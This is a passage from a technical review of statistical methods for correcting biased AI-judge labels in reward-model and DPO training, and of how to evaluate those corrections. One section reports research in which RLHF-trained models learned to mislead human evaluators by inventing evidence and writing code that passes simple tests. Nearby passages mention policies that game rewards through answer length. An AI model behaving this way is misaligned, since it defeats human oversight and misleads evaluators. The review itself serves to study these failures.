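With a pool of N comparisons, the minimum variance of any unbiased correction of this form is S/n + C²/[(N + n)V_j]. Only the second term shrinks as the pool grows, so the variance is always at least S/n. For the accurate judge, expanding the pool from 50,000 comparisons to 5 million would reduce the error from 1.73 points to 1.72. Checking 1,200 comparisons instead of 300 would halve the error.

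ABC-Align can go below this floor because it accepts some bias, but the formula for a* requires B, which the developer has to estimate from the same human labels. In the example, the second weight has the largest potential gain with the accurate judge, but that judge's gap of 2 points has a standard error of 1.8, so the data cannot show whether the best a is close to 0 or close to 1. The 1.3 points in the table are therefore a best case. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *No Free Lunch* that methods for combining biased and unbiased estimates tend to perform poorly when the bias is comparable to 1/√n, the scale of the sampling error.

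### Setting a and b during training

For reward models and DPO, ABC-Align starts with human-only training (a = 1, b = 0) and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the three gradients and combine them with the current a and b.
2. Update the model.
3. Estimate H, the dot product of the true gradient and the judge's bias.
4. Adjust a and b to reduce the squared length of the combined gradient minus 2(1 − a)H.

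PP-SSL can minimise the squared length alone because its gradient has no bias. When a is below 1, the combined gradient can also be short because the judge's bias cancels part of the true gradient. Subtracting 2(1 − a)H corrects for this. To estimate H, the method splits the checked batch in two and multiplies the human-label gradient from one half by the judge's measured bias in the other. If both came from the same comparisons, their shared noise would distort the estimate.

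The correction adds little computation. Each step processes the checked batch twice, once with each set of labels. With the batch sizes in the experiments, reward-model training processes about 11% more comparisons per step than pooled training, and DPO processes about 20% more.

A more serious problem is that n in the formula is the number of human-checked comparisons in one training step, which was 16 for reward models and 8 for DPO. With n = 16, the best a for the biased judge in the example falls from 0.98 to 0.77. A model trained with that weight settles at 0.77 × 60% + 0.23 × 40%, or about 55%, instead of 60%. Most of the batch noise averages out over many steps, but the bias does not. Choosing a to minimise the error of each step can therefore leave more bias than the size of the whole checked set would justify.

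Frankel and colleagues address this with a variant that keeps a running average of the measured bias and subtracts the part that *a* leaves uncorrected. They prove that the remaining bias shrinks to zero under standard assumptions, including fresh human labels at every step. A real human-verified set is finite, so its sampling error would remain. Their main experiments used the version without the running average.

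ABC-Align also uses a single a for the whole gradient, although a judge's bias may affect only a few features. Suppose the model has 100 adjustable numbers, each with the same unexplained variance as in the biased judge's column, but only the one for length is biased. With 300 comparisons per step, the total S/n is 100 times larger, and the best a falls to 0.39. The model would then settle at about 48% for the shorter answer, which reverses people's preference even though the overall gradient is more accurate. Developers should therefore measure length and position bias separately after training.

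### When tuning costs more than it saves

Choosing λ also uses up some of the information in the human labels. Mani and colleagues calculated the cost for averages such as win rates, assuming an unlimited pool. For normally distributed labels, the variance of the tuned estimate is

(V/n) × [1 + 1/(k − 1) − ρ²(k − 2)/(k − 1)],

where V is the variance of the human labels and ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels. If the developer uses the same n labels to choose λ and to calculate the estimate, k equals n. With cross-fitting, which chooses λ on each half of the labels and applies it to the other half, k equals n/2.

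Human labels alone have a variance of V/n. The tuned estimate is better only if ρ²(k − 2) is greater than 1, so the correlation must exceed 1/√(k − 2) in size:

| Human labels (n) | Minimum correlation, same labels | Minimum correlation, cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

When people and the judge both split their choices evenly, the correlation is 1 − 2d, where d is the disagreement rate. With 50 human labels and cross-fitting, the judge must therefore disagree with people on less than about 40% of comparisons for the correction to reduce variance. With 300 labels, the limit is 46%, and most usable judges stay below it. Even if the judge's labels are random, cross-fitting with n human labels increases the variance by only 2/(n − 2), or about 4% with 50 labels and 0.7% with 300.

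These thresholds are only approximate for preference labels, which take two values. Mani and colleagues tested the method on a protein dataset where the predictions correlated at 0.81 with the true labels. The formula implies that 8 labels are enough with cross-fitting, but the tuned estimate needed about 20 to beat the trusted labels alone. Without cross-fitting, the confidence intervals were also too narrow, and with 20 labels they contained the true value only 87% of the time.

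The warning therefore matters most for small test sets and subgroups. J in the Rogan–Gladen correction is close to the correlation when both sets of labels are evenly split, so the weakest judge in the study by Chen and colleagues, with a J of 0.14 and fewer than 50 human votes, would probably have made a tuned estimate worse.

The same argument applies to estimates of a training gradient, although a noisier gradient does not translate exactly into a worse model. ABC-Align's reinforcement-learning version is the most exposed, because it calculates a and b from the batch it is about to use. Calculating them from the previous batch would avoid this reuse, but the values would be one step out of date.

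### ABC-Align's experiments

Frankel and colleagues began with a synthetic test in which a linear reward model learned from 50 trusted comparisons and 5,000 from a biased judge. When the judge was accurate, ABC-Align almost matched training on the judge's labels alone and beat the unbiased methods, mostly on close comparisons. ABC-Align's accuracy declined gradually as the bias grew. However, the bias was mild even at the highest setting, where the judge's scoring direction typically differed from the true one by about 13 degrees, which reverses roughly 7% of comparisons.

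They then trained reward models on the Skywork-Reward preference dataset of about 80,000 comparisons, updating only the final scoring layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They kept the original labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of the comparisons (roughly 800, 4,000 or 8,000) as trusted labels. To imitate a judge, they reversed 5%, 10% or 20% of the remaining labels at random. ABC-Align had the highest accuracy on 2,000 held-out comparisons in all nine settings. With 1% trusted labels and 20% of the rest reversed, it scored 77%, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for human-only training.

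For DPO, they trained all the weights of Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, with 10% of the judge labels flipped. The table shows accuracy at this flip rate. The first three rows give the reward models' accuracy on outside benchmarks.

| Test | Trusted labels | Human-only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 5% | 61.1% | 64.8% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| PPE, human preferences | 5% | 56.9% | 59.8% | 62.3% | 65.0% |
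| PPE, mathematics | 5% | 54.4% | 57.3% | 58.9% | 61.3% |
| DPO, held-out comparisons | 5% | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
| DPO, held-out comparisons | 30% | 68% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

The DPO scores measure how often the trained policy's margin favours the answer labelled better, not whether the policy writes better answers. The trusted labels were based on UltraFeedback's ratings, which come from GPT-4 rather than humans.

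The third experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B to solve school mathematics problems using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An automatic check of the final answer provided trusted scores for 5%, 10% or 30% of the prompts, and a noisy reward model scored the rest. The model trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1% of held-out problems with 5% trusted prompts and 75.2% with 30%. PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 points lower, and pooled and human-only training did worse than PP-SSL.

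The consistent ranking is encouraging, but random flips favour a method that leaves some bias in place. Frankel and colleagues call the random-flip judge "unbiased" because it flips labels equally in both directions, but its gradient is still biased. In the background section's example, random flips cut answer A's share of the labels from 90% to 74%. The gradient with respect to the margin changes by the same amount, so B is 0.16. B is zero only when people are evenly split. Because this bias does not reverse preferences, leaving some of it in place has little effect on accuracy, whereas leaving in part of a length bias could do much more harm.

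A test of fixed weights supports this interpretation. With 5% trusted labels and 10% flips, the best fixed combination on the line a + b = 1 was about a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, with an accuracy of about 69%. On this line, the weight on g_checked is zero, so the method subtracts nothing and is just pooled training with the human share raised from 5% to 20%. The adaptive version scored about 68%, the best fixed λ for PP-SSL 67%, and PP-SSL's own tuning 64%. All these scores are well below the 77% that ABC-Align achieved in the main comparison, even though that comparison had fewer trusted labels and more flips, so the two tests probably used different training setups.

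ABC-Align's lead is also surprisingly large when flips are rare. At a 5% flip rate, at least 95% of the pooled labels are correct, yet pooled training was still at least 3 points behind. There was little bias to remove, so some of the advantage probably comes from differences in how the methods optimise the model.

### Real weak judges

Another experiment used 5% trusted labels and replaced the random flips with the preferences of weaker reward models. Frankel and colleagues report that the main weak judge disagreed with people mainly over features such as length and formatting. This experiment is therefore their most relevant test of systematic bias.

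| Judge | Agreement with trusted labels | Human-only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Random scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align beat the next-best method by 3 to 7 points. With the two weakest judges, pooled training did worse than human-only training, as one would expect from uncorrected errors.

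The result for the random judge is harder to explain. A judge that agrees with people half the time provides almost no information about their preferences, so a correction method should ignore its labels and match human-only training, as PP-SSL did. ABC-Align instead gained 5 points. Random labels discourage large margins, much as label smoothing does, and this may have reduced overfitting to the roughly 4,000 trusted comparisons. If so, ordinary regularisation might improve human-only training by a similar amount, but the experiment did not include that baseline.

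ABC-Align also did better with the judge that agreed with people 74% of the time than with the one that agreed 82% of the time. The scores differ by only 2 points, and each has a margin of error of about 1.8 points from the choice of test comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance. The table doesn't show how much the scores vary between training runs.

The most accurate judge agreed with the trusted labels on 82% of held-out comparisons, but the reward model trained with ABC-Align was right on only 76%. A developer with this judge would have ranked answers more accurately by using it directly than by training the reward model.

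## Testing whether the correction helped

A corrected model can beat one trained on the pooled labels and still be worse than one trained on the human labels alone. A useful test therefore compares the correction with every simpler option and uses enough held-out human labels to detect a loss as well as a gain.

### Baselines

| Baseline | Training data | What it means if correction does no better |
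|---|---|---|
| Human-only | Checked comparisons with human labels | The judge's labels added nothing |
| Judge-only | The pool with the judge's labels | The human labels added nothing |
| Pooled | Both, treated alike | Any gain comes from having both kinds of label, not from the correction |

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), which applies a correction to image generators, follows much of this plan. It uses human labels for 25% of the data and synthetic labels for the rest. It compares the corrected model with one trained only on the human-labeled 25% and one trained on the pooled labels. It also trains a model on human labels for the whole dataset, which shows how much room for improvement remains.

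Label smoothing, or another simple form of regularisation, is a good extra baseline because regularisation might explain gains like those ABC-Align reported with a judge that performed at chance.

Every method should have the same compute limit and the same number of settings to try. Human-only training may need to stop well before the limit, because a model can easily memorise 1,000 comparisons. Trying more settings gives a method an unfair advantage. In their comparison of cleaning methods, Yeh and Li reported the best of four removal rates for some methods, while the committee votes had no such setting. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of four equally good settings will look about 1.5 points better than it is, unless the developer chose it using separate comparisons.

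### How many test comparisons

Suppose a corrected reward model is right on 78% of comparisons and a pooled one on 75%. Only the corrected model is right on 9% of comparisons, and only the pooled model on 6%. In a test of 500 comparisons, those are 45 and 30 cases. McNemar's test gives (|45 − 30| − 1)²/75 = 2.6, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 500 comparisons, the test would detect a real 3-point difference only 41% of the time.

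For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, known as 80% power, the developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − Δ²)/Δ²

comparisons, where D is the share on which the models disagree and Δ is the difference in accuracy. With D = 0.15 and Δ = 0.03, n is about 1,300. Small differences quickly become expensive to detect:

| Models disagree on | 2-point difference | 3-point difference | 5-point difference |
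|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,950 | 860 | 310 |
| 15% | 2,930 | 1,300 | 460 |
| 25% | 4,890 | 2,170 | 780 |

Both models must judge the same comparisons. If each had its own test set, the 3-point difference would require about 3,100 comparisons per model.

Annotators' mistakes also increase the number of comparisons needed. If they err at random 10% of the time, the 3-point difference appears as 2.4 points, and the developer needs about 2,000 comparisons. Taking the majority of three labels per comparison would reduce this to about 1,460 comparisons but require almost 4,400 labels, so it is cheaper to detect a difference by labeling more comparisons once each.

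### Several training runs

Even a large test set cannot show whether a result would hold after retraining. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between training runs, the difference between one run of each method has a standard error of 2.1 points from training variation alone, so a 3-point gain could easily be due to chance. Five runs of each method reduce this standard error to 0.9 points.

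Each run should use a different sample of checked comparisons as well as a different random seed. Otherwise, every run repeats the same sampling error in the correction. One way to vary the samples is to draw each one with replacement from the checked set.

A "run" in a published experiment does not always involve retraining the model. In the FA-DPO experiments, Xu and colleagues averaged accuracy over five runs, but they describe each run as a new random draw of 1,000 test comparisons. Differences between these runs therefore reflect which comparisons were drawn, not variation in training.

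### Dividing the human labels

Each human label in the test set leaves one fewer for the correction. The table shows 2,000 human labels divided between testing and correction, assuming that the models disagree on 15% of comparisons and the judge disagrees with people on 22%.

| Test comparisons | Left for correction | Chance of detecting a 3-point gain | Margin of error in the judge's disagreement rate |
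|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,800 | 19% | ±1.9 points |
| 500 | 1,500 | 41% | ±2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 69% | ±2.6 points |
| 1,300 | 700 | 80% | ±3.1 points |

A developer with only 500 human labels cannot both fit a correction and test it well. It may be better to use a cautious correction, test for large failures, and accept that a gain of 2 or 3 points will remain unproven.

To measure the difference in accuracy between two finished reward models, people need to label only the comparisons on which the models disagree, because the others cannot affect that difference. Of 1,300 random comparisons reserved for testing, that would be about 195. The saving shrinks when the test includes several methods and runs, because people must then label every comparison on which any two models disagree. Labeling only disagreements also doesn't reveal how accurate each model is overall.

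### Why the labelling judge cannot be the only evaluator

The judge that supplied the training labels makes the same errors when it evaluates the corrected policy. For example, the length-biased judge in the background section reverses 60% of human choices for the shorter answer. Suppose people prefer the corrected policy's answers to the judge-only policy's 60% of the time, and the corrected policy's answers are always shorter. The judge would give the corrected policy a win rate of 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, so a successful correction would appear to have failed.

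Contamination can also be harder to notice. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on data the judges generated. They trained two versions of a small model (the students), one on data from GPT-4o and one on data from Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had both judges compare the students' answers. Their leakage score measures the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The score was 23.6% when the students had learned from the judges' answers, and 5.2% when they had learned only from the judges' preference labels through DPO. For evenly matched students, 5.2% means a win rate of 52.6% under the related judge and 47.4% under the other. This 5.2-point gap is larger than any of DB-DPO's gains over pooled training in its main experiments.

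The size of the effect depends on the judges. When the student models were trained on answers, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage as judges. But using a different model from the same family does not guarantee independence. The leakage score was still 8.9% when the judges were closely related to the models that wrote the training answers, and 2.8% when they were more distantly related. The judges could not reliably recognise answers from their student models, so asking a judge whether it is biased would not help.

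When a model replaces people as the source of trusted labels, it needs the same scrutiny. In the summarisation experiment by Xia and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the trusted labels. Raising their share from 5% to 30% increased DIPO+'s win rate from 72.0% to 76.6% with Haiku as the judge, but only from 71.6% to 71.9% with GPT-6 Luna as the judge. The additional labels may mainly have taught the policy Haiku's preferences.

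A judge from another model family is a better evaluator than the original judge, but the two may share biases, so some human labels are still necessary. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on human-labelled comparisons involving models related to GPT-4. Their measure of error in favour of those models was 17.8 without a remedy. It was 18.3 with a warning in the judge's instructions, 18.7 with paraphrased answers, and 7.3 after calibrating the judge on a held-out set.

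### RewardBench 2 and Preference Proxy Evaluations

Public benchmarks can show whether a correction has damaged a reward model's general abilities. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most areas, the reward model must score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25%. The labels come from automatic checks, AI judges and manual review. They measure correctness more than taste, so a correction towards the preferences of a developer's own annotators might not raise the score. Some areas are also small. Precise instructions has only 160 prompts, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of almost 8 percentage points.

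*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which comes closer to measuring what people prefer. One part contains 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena on answers by 20 models. The other has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics and coding, and 32 sampled answers for each prompt. It tests whether a reward model can pick out a correct answer among many similar ones from the same model.

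### From reward-model accuracy to better answers

Frick and colleagues tested whether such scores predict the quality of a trained policy. They had nine reward models label answers to the same 8,000 prompts, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of labels with DPO, and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with policy quality. Four of the nine policies scored below the untrained model, but the differences were within the margin of error.

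The 0.77 is uncertain because it comes from only nine policies, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. It is also optimistic because it was the best result among many measures. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted policy quality better than its average did. A developer should therefore check whether the correction made the reward model worse in any category, even if the average improved.

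How well a benchmark predicts a reward model's usefulness also depends on how the developer uses the model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests. RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. But when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Policies did much worse when they and the reward model came from different base models. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a prerequisite for good training but "not sufficient". A fair test should therefore use the same base model for the corrected reward model and the baselines.

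Two reward models with almost equal scores can have opposite effects. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which explain their reasons before choosing an answer. The models' accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and PPE. When each model supervised reinforcement learning of the same policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks.

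Lai and colleagues attribute this to right answers chosen for the wrong reasons, such as preferring a reply for its bullet points when its real merit was empathy. On PPE, 62% of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 37% for Qwen3-14B. A policy can learn to exploit such reasons. The explanation is plausible but depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and graded the models against them. Gemini 3 Pro also scored best on this measure, as one would expect if its grading is biased towards its own reasoning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a simpler form of exploitation, in which a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

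When some preference labels are wrong, a DPO model's accuracy can fall much less than its answer quality, or much more. Xu and colleagues tested this by flipping labels in the training data for plain DPO. On the HH_Golden dialogue dataset, flipping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy only from 98.9% to 93.5%, but the win rate over the starting model fell from 87% to 34%. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% reduced accuracy from 68% to 52%, barely better than guessing, while the win rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

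The final test should have people compare answers from the corrected policy with answers from the best baseline, in random order and without knowing which is which. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% power takes about 780 comparisons, and detecting 60% takes about 200. If that is too expensive, people can label a smaller sample to check an independent AI judge. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a small human evaluation this way and found that people and the AI judge favoured the same method in all six comparisons. Such agreement is useful evidence of which method is better, but it does not confirm the size of the gain.

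### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Margins keep growing but held-out accuracy does not | The assumed flip rate is too high, or the model is memorising checked disagreements | Lower the flip rate, cap margins or stop earlier |
| Gains only on answers of average length | One flip rate hides differences between length groups, or the checked set has few very short or long answers | Measure flips by length and check more answers at the extremes |
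| Gains only under the labelling judge | The policy has learned that judge's tastes | Compare answers with people and with a judge from another family |
| Results change with a few checked comparisons | A few disagreements or large weights dominate the correction | Limit the weights, correct less strongly or check more comparisons |

The last problem is common with small checked sets. With 300 comparisons, five extra disagreements in the same direction move the measured gap by 1.7 points. A developer can look for this problem by repeatedly leaving out a random tenth of the checked set and retraining.

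### How realistic the evidence is

Experiments on correction methods range from simulations to real judges and real annotators:

| Setting | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Injected random flips | rDPO on film reviews, ROPO, most ABC-Align tests | Real judges also make patterned errors |
| Constructed biases | FA-DPO, DB-DPO, DIPO | The researchers chose the bias, and it may suit their method |
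| Real judges, with AI in place of people | RLTHF, in part | The trusted labels may be easier for a model to learn than human ones |
| Real judges and real human labels | Skywork-Reward-V2, DIAL | Few experiments, with different goals |

In simulations by Luo and colleagues where label flips depended on an irrelevant feature, their method did best, but its error in the learned direction was 0.566, only slightly below DPO's 0.591. When such flips affected 40% of labels, no method recovered the right direction. PLC-DPO found nearly every flip in these simulations, but only 30–37% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

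The third level has few clear examples. RLTHF fits only in part, because a reward model had altered some of its human labels. Frankel and colleagues' test of ABC-Align with weak reward models as judges also belongs near this level, but it measured only a reward model's accuracy. DB-DPO and DIPO mostly combined constructed biases with AI stand-ins, so they have the weaknesses of both levels.

The evidence at the most realistic level is better for measurement, as in DIAL's rankings, than for training. Skywork-Reward-V2 needed roughly 100,000 new human labels for its gains. None of the projects in the table trained a policy with a few thousand new human labels and then had people compare its answers with those of a human-only baseline.

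## Why correction weakens when the policy is better than its judge

The corrections described so far need a judge whose labels are informative and people who can tell when those labels are wrong. Both become harder to find as the policy improves.

### Writing an answer and judging one

A judge's labels don't necessarily get worse when the policy writes better answers than the judge could. The flip rate depends on whether the judge can tell which of two answers is better, which is often easier than writing either. A judge that cannot factorise a large number can still multiply two proposed factors to check them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes three forms of this gap: recognising a name is easier than recalling it, checking a solution can take less computation than finding one, and a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it. Language models can likewise prefer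 a stronger model's answers to their own.

The gap in difficulty between judging and producing answers varies by task. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that most studies find checking easier than writing, but cites one in which models were better at writing the expected results of software tests than at telling which ones were correct. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), models found it much easier to pick the right answer from a list than to produce it, but judging a single answer without a reference answer was almost as hard as producing one. A preference comparison is probably easier than judging a single answer, because the judge can contrast two answers, but harder than picking the right answer from a list, because both may be wrong.

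*JudgeBench* (2024) compared how accurately four models chose between two answers with how accurately they solved the same problems. The two accuracies were close overall, but judging was easier than solving in mathematics and harder in coding. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose correctly 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

The ability to solve problems and the ability to judge answers go together partly because judges often check an answer by solving the problem themselves. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) examined cases where judges had rejected correct answers to hard problems. In 39% of them, the judge's written reasoning contained a mistake in its own solution. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025) found that judges without a reference answer agreed well with experts only on questions they could answer correctly themselves. The flip rate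 may therefore be high when a policy outperforms its judge, but only human checks can measure it.

### Flip rates go stale

A flip rate measured on a fixed pool of answers stays correct throughout DPO training on that pool, because the answers do not change. The rate can become outdated when the policy writes new answers and the judge labels them, as in repeated rounds of DPO. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, since the reward model has to score answers unlike those it was trained on.

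A judge can miss far more wrong answers when a stronger model writes them. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as both writers and judges on problems with known answers. To compare the writers fairly, they used only problems that every writer had got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes, while strong models more often made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

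These judges marked one answer at a time, but the results give a rough idea of what would happen in comparisons. Suppose a judge marks two answers separately, one right and one wrong, and guesses when it gives both the same mark. If its errors on the two are independent, it picks the right answer with probability

½ × (share of correct answers it accepts + share of wrong answers it rejects).

If the judge accepted 95% of correct answers, the flip rate would be 18.5% for the weaker writer and 44% for the stronger one. A judge that reads the answers side by side might flip fewer labels, because it can see where they differ.

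Suppose a developer measures a 15% flip rate on the starting model's answers and keeps using that figure after the true rate has risen to 35%. The table covers a comparison in which flips are random and 90% of people prefer answer A.

| | Starting answers | Later answers |
|---|---|---|
| True flip rate | 15% | 35% |
| Judge's labels that favour A | 78% | 62% |
| Preference for A learned by rDPO, assuming 15% | 90% | 67% |
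| Clean labels that 50,000 judge labels are worth | 24,500 | 4,500 |

The outdated correction recovers only a small part of the lost preference, but correcting too little is safer than correcting too much.

Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose the developer compares the policy with an older model, and the judge at first wrongly favours the older model in 10% of comparisons and the policy in 5%. The judge's win rate for the policy is then 5 points too low. If those error rates later rise to 27% and 8%, the win rate is 19 points too low. Adding back the original 5 points still leaves it 14 points too low, enough to make a clear improvement look like a decline.

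A judge's errors can even reverse a ranking of models. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves this for questions with two possible answers, when the judge's own answers serve as the key and the evaluated models are right wherever the judge is right. If the judge is 70% accurate, a model with 80% accuracy differs from it on 10% of questions and scores 90%, while a model with 95% accuracy differs on 25% and scores only 75%. Real models do not fit this pattern perfectly. With Llama-3 70B's answers as the key, the ranking of ten leading models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

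### Labels lose their value near 50%

As the flip rate ε approaches one half, the judge's labels become almost independent of what people prefer. Under the (1 − 2ε)² rule for random flips, 50,000 judge labels with a 45% flip rate are roughly as informative as 500 clean labels, which is fewer than many human-checked sets contain.

The correction also becomes very sensitive to the estimated error rate. With 1,000 checked comparisons and annotators who make no mistakes, a measured rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 3 points. The divisor in rDPO, 1 − 2ε, could therefore be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.16. If the developer cautiously uses the lower end, about 42%, and the true rate is 45%, rDPO turns a 90% preference into 75%.

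A judge with an average flip rate near 50% can still be useful on some comparisons. Suppose it flips 10% of labels on an easy eighth of the pool and guesses on the rest, for an overall flip rate of 45%. The 6,250 easy labels are worth 6,250 × 0.8², or 4,000 clean ones, which is eight times what the whole pool is worth if all its labels are treated alike. To benefit, the developer has to identify the easy comparisons without taking the judge's labels as proof that they are easy, and the policy will learn mostly about easy comparisons.

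A flip rate above 50% would in principle also be informative, since reversing the labels would make most of them correct. Zhou and colleagues found judges that scored below chance on hard verbal reasoning problems. Relying on reversal would be risky, though, because a small change in the policy's answers could bring the rate below 50% and make the reversal harmful.

### When people cannot check the answers

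Human labels can also go stale. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with reinforcement learning and asked people to evaluate the models' answers before and after training. Some evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after reading the model's choice and argument. Others had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both tasks had answer keys that the evaluators could not see.

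| Task and source of reward | Human error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The trained models were hardly more accurate than before, but people approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On reading questions, the models had learned to invent or select supporting evidence. On programming tasks, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to try. Training on a reward shaped by human approval, or something like it, is therefore enough for a policy to defeat human checking, even if the policy becomes no more capable. The models had about 7 billion parameters and the evaluators worked under tight time limits, so the exact error rates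 may not apply to today's models or to more careful annotators.

Errors this frequent would make the judge's flip rate almost impossible to measure. The adjustment for human error divides by 1 − 2h, where h is the annotators' error rate. Suppose annotators made errors on comparisons at the rates in the programming test, independently of the judge, and the developer knew those rates exactly. With 1,000 checked comparisons and a true flip rate of 35%, the margin of error would be about 8 points at the original human error rate and 36 points at the later one.

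Independent errors push the measured disagreement between the judge and the annotators towards 50%, which should alert the developer. Shared errors hide the problem because they don't show up as disagreement. If the judge and the annotators are each wrong on 35% of comparisons, and both are wrong on 30%, they disagree on only 10%. The judge then appears to be 90% accurate, and a method that subtracts the measured gap leaves most of its errors in place.

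People and AI judges can make the same errors for several reasons. A confident, well-organised wrong answer may mislead both. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, judges trained on human evaluations also inherit the biases in them. Seeing the judge's output can sway even expert annotators. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), the similarity between experts' and a model's annotations of transcripts rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when the experts saw the model's suggestions.

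Repeat labels may not reveal this influence. When Schroeder and colleagues showed annotators GPT's suggested tags already filled in, all five annotators were more likely to agree with one another. A developer who estimates human error from disagreements between annotators would conclude that the labels had improved.

### The factor-of-two theorem

Even with perfect human labels, a weak judge can save only a limited number of them. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no debiasing method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Their theorem is about estimating a model's score, such as its accuracy on a test. It relies on these assumptions:

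- People and the judge each give every answer a score of 0 or 1, and the human scores are correct.
- The human-scored answers are a random sample. The judge scores these and any number of others.
- The estimate is unbiased however the judge errs, and the method does not use the content of the prompts to predict those errors.
- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

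A judge that is no better than the model meets the last condition only if judging is about as hard as answering. When judging is much easier, the judge's agreement rate can exceed the model's accuracy, and the limit no longer applies.

The proof depends on the correlation ρ between the human and judge scores. Let b be the evaluated model's accuracy. The argument has four steps:

1. With unlimited judge labels, the tuned form of prediction-powered inference has a variance of b(1 − b)(1 − ρ²)/n. Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased method does better, so n human labels can do the work of at most n/(1 − ρ²).
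2. Let r be the probability that an answer is right, given the judge's score. Then ρ² = 1 − E[r(1 − r)]/[b(1 − b)], where E is the average over answers. If r is always 0 or 1, the judge's score settles the matter and ρ² is 1.
3. Now imagine a judge that calls each answer right with probability r. It would disagree with people at a rate of 2E[r(1 − r)]. If the original judge is no more accurate than the model, this rate is at least the model's own error rate, so E[r(1 − r)] is at least (1 − b)/2.
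4. Substituting this gives ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b). The saving factor, 1/(1 − ρ²), is therefore at most 2b, which cannot exceed 2.

The limit is thus 1.6 for a model that is right 80% of the time, so 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's labels could replace at most 1,600 human labels. The limit falls to 1.125 in the ranking example above, where the model is right wherever the judge is right. It rises if the judge is better than the model. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with half as many errors as the model can reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of 4.

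A high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves every answer agrees with people 90% of the time but provides no information about which answers are wrong. A judge that accepts 97% of correct answers and rejects 17% of wrong ones agrees with people on 89% of this model's answers, but combining its labels with 1,000 human labels would give only about the precision of 1,040 human labels alone.

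The savings that Dorner and colleagues measured were often well below 2. They calculated the best possible factor from the correlations in real evaluations:

- **MMLU:** The factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, which was far weaker than they were.
- **MT-Bench:** With GPT-4 as the judge and experts as the reference, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it.
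- **TruthfulQA:** On this test of common misconceptions, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

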